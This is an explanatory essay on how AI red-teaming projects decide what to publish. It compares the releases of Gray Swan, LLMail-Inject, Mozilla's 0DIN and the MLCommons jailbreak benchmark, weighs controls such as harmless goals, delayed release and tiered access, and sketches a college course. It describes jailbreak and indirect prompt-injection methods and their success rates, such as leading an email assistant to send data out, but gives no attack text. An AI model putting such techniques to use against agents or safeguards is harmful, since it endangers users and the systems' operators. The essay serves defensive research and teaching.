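Safe defaults do little against deliberate misuse, so a project also has to decide what to publish. It can decide separately for the code, attacks, judge, target model and logs. Several recent projects have published some of these and withheld others.

### What recent projects released

Gray Swan published the test kit from its 2025 indirect-injection contest, so anyone can try their own attacks in the contest's scenarios against any model. The kit leaves out the participants' attacks, but Dziemian and colleagues separately released 95 of the 8,648 that succeeded, about 1 per cent. Developers who took part received the attacks on their own models and on open-weight models, but not on their rivals' closed models. Only the British and American government institutes received all the attacks.

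Outsiders can also ask Gray Swan to test a model on a set of 2,679 successful attacks. They get a score without seeing the attacks, as long as Gray Swan runs the model. If the model ran on the outsider's server, the outsider could record every attack.

Microsoft and its partners were much more open with LLMail-Inject. Abdelnabi and colleagues released the platform, details of the defences and all 208,095 distinct prompts, labelled by type of attack. They noted that one similar contest had released no attacks, and another had released only those its organisers considered lower in quality. But outsiders can't rebuild LLMail-Inject completely, because one of its defences is a Microsoft classifier trained on private data.

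The LLMail-Inject data supports research that isn't possible with 95 weak attacks. A researcher can pick out the roughly 29,000 prompts that made the assistant send the email, or the 3,000 that also got past the defences, and use them to train or test a filter. Attackers can use the same lists against email assistants and other agents. With some adaptation, the attacks worked 37 per cent of the time on a simple coding agent and 28 to 45 per cent on file-management tasks.

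Mozilla's *0DIN is open-sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it* describes a third approach. 0DIN, Mozilla's AI security team, pays researchers who find new ways to attack models. It has released a scanner, built on NVIDIA's garak, with 179 community probes and six from its bug bounty. Companies that buy the managed edition get nearly 500 more, based on techniques 0DIN hasn't yet made public. Mozilla argues that keeping its tools private would make 0DIN only marginally stronger and leave the rest of the internet weaker.

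| Project | Open to everyone | Kept back | Who can use the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's 2025 injection contest | Test kit and 95 attacks | All other attacks | Developers in part, two government institutes in full |
| LLMail-Inject | Platform, defence details, all prompts and labels | One proprietary classifier | Microsoft |
| RedTeam Arena | Code | Data, for a short period | Everyone later, under the original plan |
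| 0DIN | Scanner and 185 probes | Nearly 500 newer probes | Paying customers |
| MLCommons benchmark | Types of attack, scoring rules, main results | Attack prompts, code and the judge's settings | Authorised auditors and researchers |

### The MLCommons benchmark

MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, published its first complete jailbreak benchmark in October 2026. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) put 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight models, first in plain words and then disguised with known jailbreaks. The requests covered 11 kinds of harm, from defamation to weapons capable of mass killing. The models gave unsafe answers to 11.08 per cent of the plain requests and 18.65 per cent of the disguised ones.

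The benchmark's main measure is the Resilience Gap, which is the share of safe answers to plain requests minus the share of safe answers under attack:

(100 − 11.08) − (100 − 18.65) = 88.92 − 81.35 = 7.57 percentage points.

The jailbreaks added about 76 unsafe answers per 1,000. An attack success rate of 18.65 per cent would overstate their effect, because the models often gave unsafe answers without them. The gap can also mislead on its own, since a model that answers every harmful request has a gap of zero.

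The gap averaged about 21 points for the three smaller models, which, given the overall average, implies roughly zero for the five larger ones. Three of those five gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. Maple and colleagues can't yet tell whether these models detected the jailbreaks, failed to interpret the disguised requests, or gave answers that the judge misclassified.

The judge is a serious weakness. When the team compared it with human labels on a separate set of answers, it passed 16.4 per cent of the unsafe answers and flagged 37.9 per cent of the safe ones. These error rates can't hold for the whole benchmark, because the judge would then have flagged at least 37.9 per cent of all answers, even if every one was safe. It flagged only 18.65 per cent under attack. The benchmark probably contains a larger share of plain refusals than the separate set, and these are easy to judge. MLCommons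 published the error rates, so outsiders can notice the mismatch, but they can't investigate it without the judge and the answers.

MLCommons withheld the attack prompts and code because they could help attackers, and because developers could train their models on them and raise the models' scores without making them safer. The team treated every release as irreversible and considered the worst realistic harm it might cause. The team also withheld each model's results for particular harms, mainly because it couldn't yet give reliable margins of error.

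Authorised auditors and researchers can ask to see the full evidence. Maple and colleagues mention only one review, in which a member organisation examined the attack code. Staff of Google DeepMind, NVIDIA and Microsoft co-wrote the paper, and two of the eight models are Google's, so a review by someone outside the industry would be more convincing.

MLCommons used open-weight models partly to control who kept its prompts. It still rented the computing from Together AI, and it lost two of the ten models it had chosen when that company changed its service.

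### Harmless goals and weak targets

The easiest control to adopt is to give learners goals that harm nobody when achieved. The public exercise that Humane Intelligence ran with NIST in 2024 used three such goals, and NIST (2025) told participants what each one represented. Television spoilers stood in for private, proprietary or dangerous information. Meals that ignored someone's diet represented problems such as bias, and invented landmarks represented any confident false claim by a model. Participants also succeeded if the chatbot withheld something it was supposed to provide, so a chatbot could not pass by refusing everything.

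Giving attackers harmless goals makes it safer to admit strangers and publish the logs, but people can still learn to attack. In most levels of LLMail-Inject, the goal was to make the assistant send the word "confirmation" to a certain address, and a similar attack could make it send a password instead. Someone who copies the code can also write a harmful goal, although the target model may still refuse.

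The main drawback of harmless goals is that they make tests less realistic. Often only an instruction in the chatbot's prompt protects a spoiler, whereas training and separate filters may protect information about weapons. The MLCommons results suggest that success with one kind of content doesn't reliably predict success with another. Jailbreaks raised the rate of unsafe answers by 14.20 points for weapons but lowered it by 2.64 points for sexual content. Harmless goals reduce realism less in tests of indirect prompt injection, because the agent uses the same tool whether the email is harmless or not.

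It can also be hard to judge whether a tester has met a harmless goal. Before any calibration, NIST's annotators made 741 judgments about whether a chatbot had broken its rules, and couldn't decide in 111 of them (15 per cent). A goal that a program can check avoids most of these doubts.

Organisers can also choose a weak model as the target. A small model usually contains less knowledge, so a successful jailbreak produces less useful information, and many of the attacks that work on it fail against stronger models. Beginners also succeed sooner, but they may conclude that every model is as easy to jailbreak, even though the larger models in the MLCommons test barely got worse under attack.

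This control also stops working once someone copies the code, because they can connect it to a stronger model by changing a few settings. An organiser could lock the code to one model, but then it would no longer be model-neutral, and a programmer could remove the lock. After the switch, the stronger model's own safeguards are the only protection left.

### Delayed release and tiered access to data

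Delaying the publication of new attacks gives vendors time to fix flaws before attackers read about them. LMSYS planned a short delay for the data from RedTeam Arena, and 0DIN adds probes to its open library as it discloses the techniques behind them. In the meantime, learners practise on older attacks and other researchers can't check the results. A delay works even if the code is open, because the code doesn't include the unpublished attacks, but it gives no further protection once they are published.

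A fixed delay before releasing attacks may be too short. Participants had written all the LLMail-Inject attacks by April 2025, yet 47 per cent of those researchers replayed on a later model, GPT-5 mini, still worked. It would be safer to test each attack on current models and release it only when it mostly fails. Gray Swan used a similar rule for its 95 attacks, none of which worked on a closed model. But the public then gets the weakest attacks, and a filter that stops all of them may still miss the strong ones.

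Delays help less with open-weight models, which developers can't update centrally, but a developer can at least warn those most at risk. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Z.ai alerted organisations to flaws in their systems before it released the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026.

0DIN also earns money from delaying publication. If customers pay for techniques that nobody else has, Mozilla has a reason to publish them later than safety requires. Publishing a time limit for each probe, and a reason for any extension, would solve most of this problem. Mozilla's announcement also doesn't explain how it checks who is buying.

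Tiered access means giving some people more of the data than others. It limits the misuse of strong attacks better than the other controls, because someone who copies the public code still doesn't have them. It also lets trusted researchers check results that would be too risky to publish. However, the organiser decides whom to trust, and students and independent researchers are likely to get access last, as they do with vetted access to models.

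The protection also weakens as more organisations receive the data. If 20 organisations hold a set of attacks and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 per cent. With five organisations it is about 10 per cent. Gray Swan gives each developer only part of the data, which makes sense because a leak from one developer would expose less.

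### Logs that stay with the learner

Local logs mostly protect the learner. There is no central archive of everyone's attacks to steal, and a company can't reuse a learner's work without asking. But local logs also benefit people with bad intentions, because they hide misuse from anyone who might have spotted it.

They also make results harder to verify, because a user can delete her failures and publish only her successes. Maple and colleagues suggest timestamped submissions and confidential appendices for benchmarks, and a small project could adopt a simple version. The user would publish her settings, the number of attempts and a digital fingerprint of the log, which changes if anyone edits the file. If someone questioned her results, she could show the full log to a reviewer, who would check it against the fingerprint. This would reveal later edits, but not whether she had left out some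 runs from the start.

### Open-weight models trained without dangerous material

Users can train away an open-weight model's refusals, so its developer can try to keep dangerous abilities out of the model from the start.

The Chinese company Moonshot tried to limit the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it released in early November 2026. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data and exercises. The model then solved 81.0 per cent of the problems in Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a similar version without these measures solved 90.5 per cent. Moonshot said it didn't want to release open weights that extended the frontier of hacking ability.

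Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5* reports that Kimi K3, the predecessor to K3.1 Pro, scored only 33 per cent. Filtering removed 9.5 points, or about a sixth, of the 57.5-point gain that K3.1 Pro would otherwise have made. Moonshot's team concluded that better general coding data had also improved the model's hacking. Filtering probably also had less effect because the model was built on K3. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a further-trained version of K3, so it would have kept much of what K3 had learned.

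Filtering may still have reduced the marginal risk. ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* lists a score of 85.7 per cent for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash on the same test. The filtered model was therefore slightly behind a model people could already use, whereas the unfiltered one would have been ahead. But Colville reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis gave K3.1 Pro the highest cybersecurity score of any open-weight model, and that the model refused none of the company's questions.

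An ability left out of a model is also missing from every copy, whereas a filter on a vendor's server doesn't carry over when someone copies the model. But Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* notes that the licence allows further training, so a skilled group could try to teach the model what Moonshot left out. The weights take up about 1.4 terabytes even when compressed, which puts this beyond most individuals but not beyond a well-funded criminal group or a government. Leaving out abilities also makes the model less useful to defenders, who need to recognise and reproduce attacks.

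The ideal target for red-teaming practice would be a capable model that refuses dangerous requests and has little dangerous knowledge to reveal. K3.1 Pro doesn't meet that standard for hacking, because it still has most of its hacking ability and seems to refuse few hacking requests. Filtering also does almost nothing to prevent indirect prompt injection, since an agent can be made to forward an email to the wrong person without knowing anything about hacking.

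### A public college with two groups of students

Suppose a public college wants to teach 30 beginners, most of whom can't program, and a smaller group of advanced students who can. Some of the beginners are under 18, so they can't join Gray Swan's Arena.

The beginners could attack a small open-weight model through a chat window on the college's server. The model plays a film guide, and the teacher gives it the plot of an invented murder mystery whose killer has an unusual name. Students try to make the guide reveal the name, and a program checks each reply for it. If a student gets the guide to spell the name backwards, the program will miss it, so she should be able to appeal to the teacher. Other students write the guide's instructions and lose points if it refuses to name the film's director.

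The college wouldn't have to design all of this. NIST's *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI* page links to the plan and interface code for the 2024 exercise, and in September 2026 NIST published a manual for planning similar ones. A student who copied the whole exercise would get a model she could already download and the name of a fictional murderer. The teacher would keep the logs on the college's server, read them when something went wrong and delete them after the course.

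The main weakness is that the target model is easy to attack. In the last lesson, students could repeat the exercise on a much larger open-weight model through a paid service to see which of their methods still worked.

The advanced students could start with LLMail-Inject, because the college can run the whole email assistant with a current open-weight model and invented messages. They would study some of the published attacks, write new ones, and switch defences on and off. They would then use Gray Swan's kit for scenarios with shopping, coding and computer-use agents. Anything that can run commands should stay in a sandbox without internet access.

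A stronger target is harder to provide. To run K3.1 Pro, the college would need at least 18 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold the compressed weights. Moonshot's own service costs $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, so, as in the earlier estimate, a month of agent exercises for a class of 30 would cost about $882. Moonshot would see the students' attacks and could close the account, but the college could move to another company that hosts the same weights, which it couldn't do with a closed model.

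Students aged 18 or over could practise against current closed models on Gray Swan's Arena, where the vendors have agreed to the attacks. This seems better than using the college's own account with a vendor that prohibits jailbreaking.

The college also needs a rule for attacks that work on real products. Students should report these privately and leave the exact text out of any public coursework, while the teacher keeps the full record for marking. The coursework could still give the type of attack, the target, the settings and the success rate. Enrolment gives the college some control over who takes part, since it knows the students and can remove one from the course.

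### The designs compared

The table compares the college's two local set-ups with the other main designs. Independence means no developer of the tested models can control or stop the exercise. Access refers to who can take part or use the materials, and realism refers to how closely the exercise resembles attacks on systems in use. Misuse control covers the material a design releases and the operator's power to intervene. Reproducibility means an outsider can repeat the work and check the result. The ratings are judgments based on release terms and rules, since nobody has measured most of these properties.

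| Design | Independence | Access | Realism | Misuse control | Reproducibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners' set-up: small local model, harmless goals | High | High, no programming needed | Low | Medium: little worth taking, no control over copies | High |
| Advanced set-up: local agents in a sandbox | High | Medium: needs programming and better hardware | Medium | Low: teaches strong techniques, no control over copies | High |
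| Open code with a closed commercial model | Low: the vendor can end it | Medium: needs an account, money and permission | High | Medium: the vendor can watch and refuse | Low: the vendor can change the model |
| Gray Swan's contests | Medium: developers sponsor and help design them | Medium: free, but only for adults in permitted countries | High | High: most attacks stay private | Low: the kit is public, most attacks aren't |
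| LLMail-Inject after release | Medium: Microsoft ran it, but anyone can copy it | High | Medium: realistic task, old original models | Low: all the attacks are public | High, except for one defence |
| 0DIN's scanner | High: works with models from any developer | High for the open probes, paid for the rest | Medium: real techniques, but fixed attacks | Medium: new techniques reach buyers first | High for the open probes, low for the rest |
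| MLCommons benchmark | Medium: developers' staff take part | Low: most people see only the results | Medium: current models, but single messages and no tools | High | Low without authorised access |
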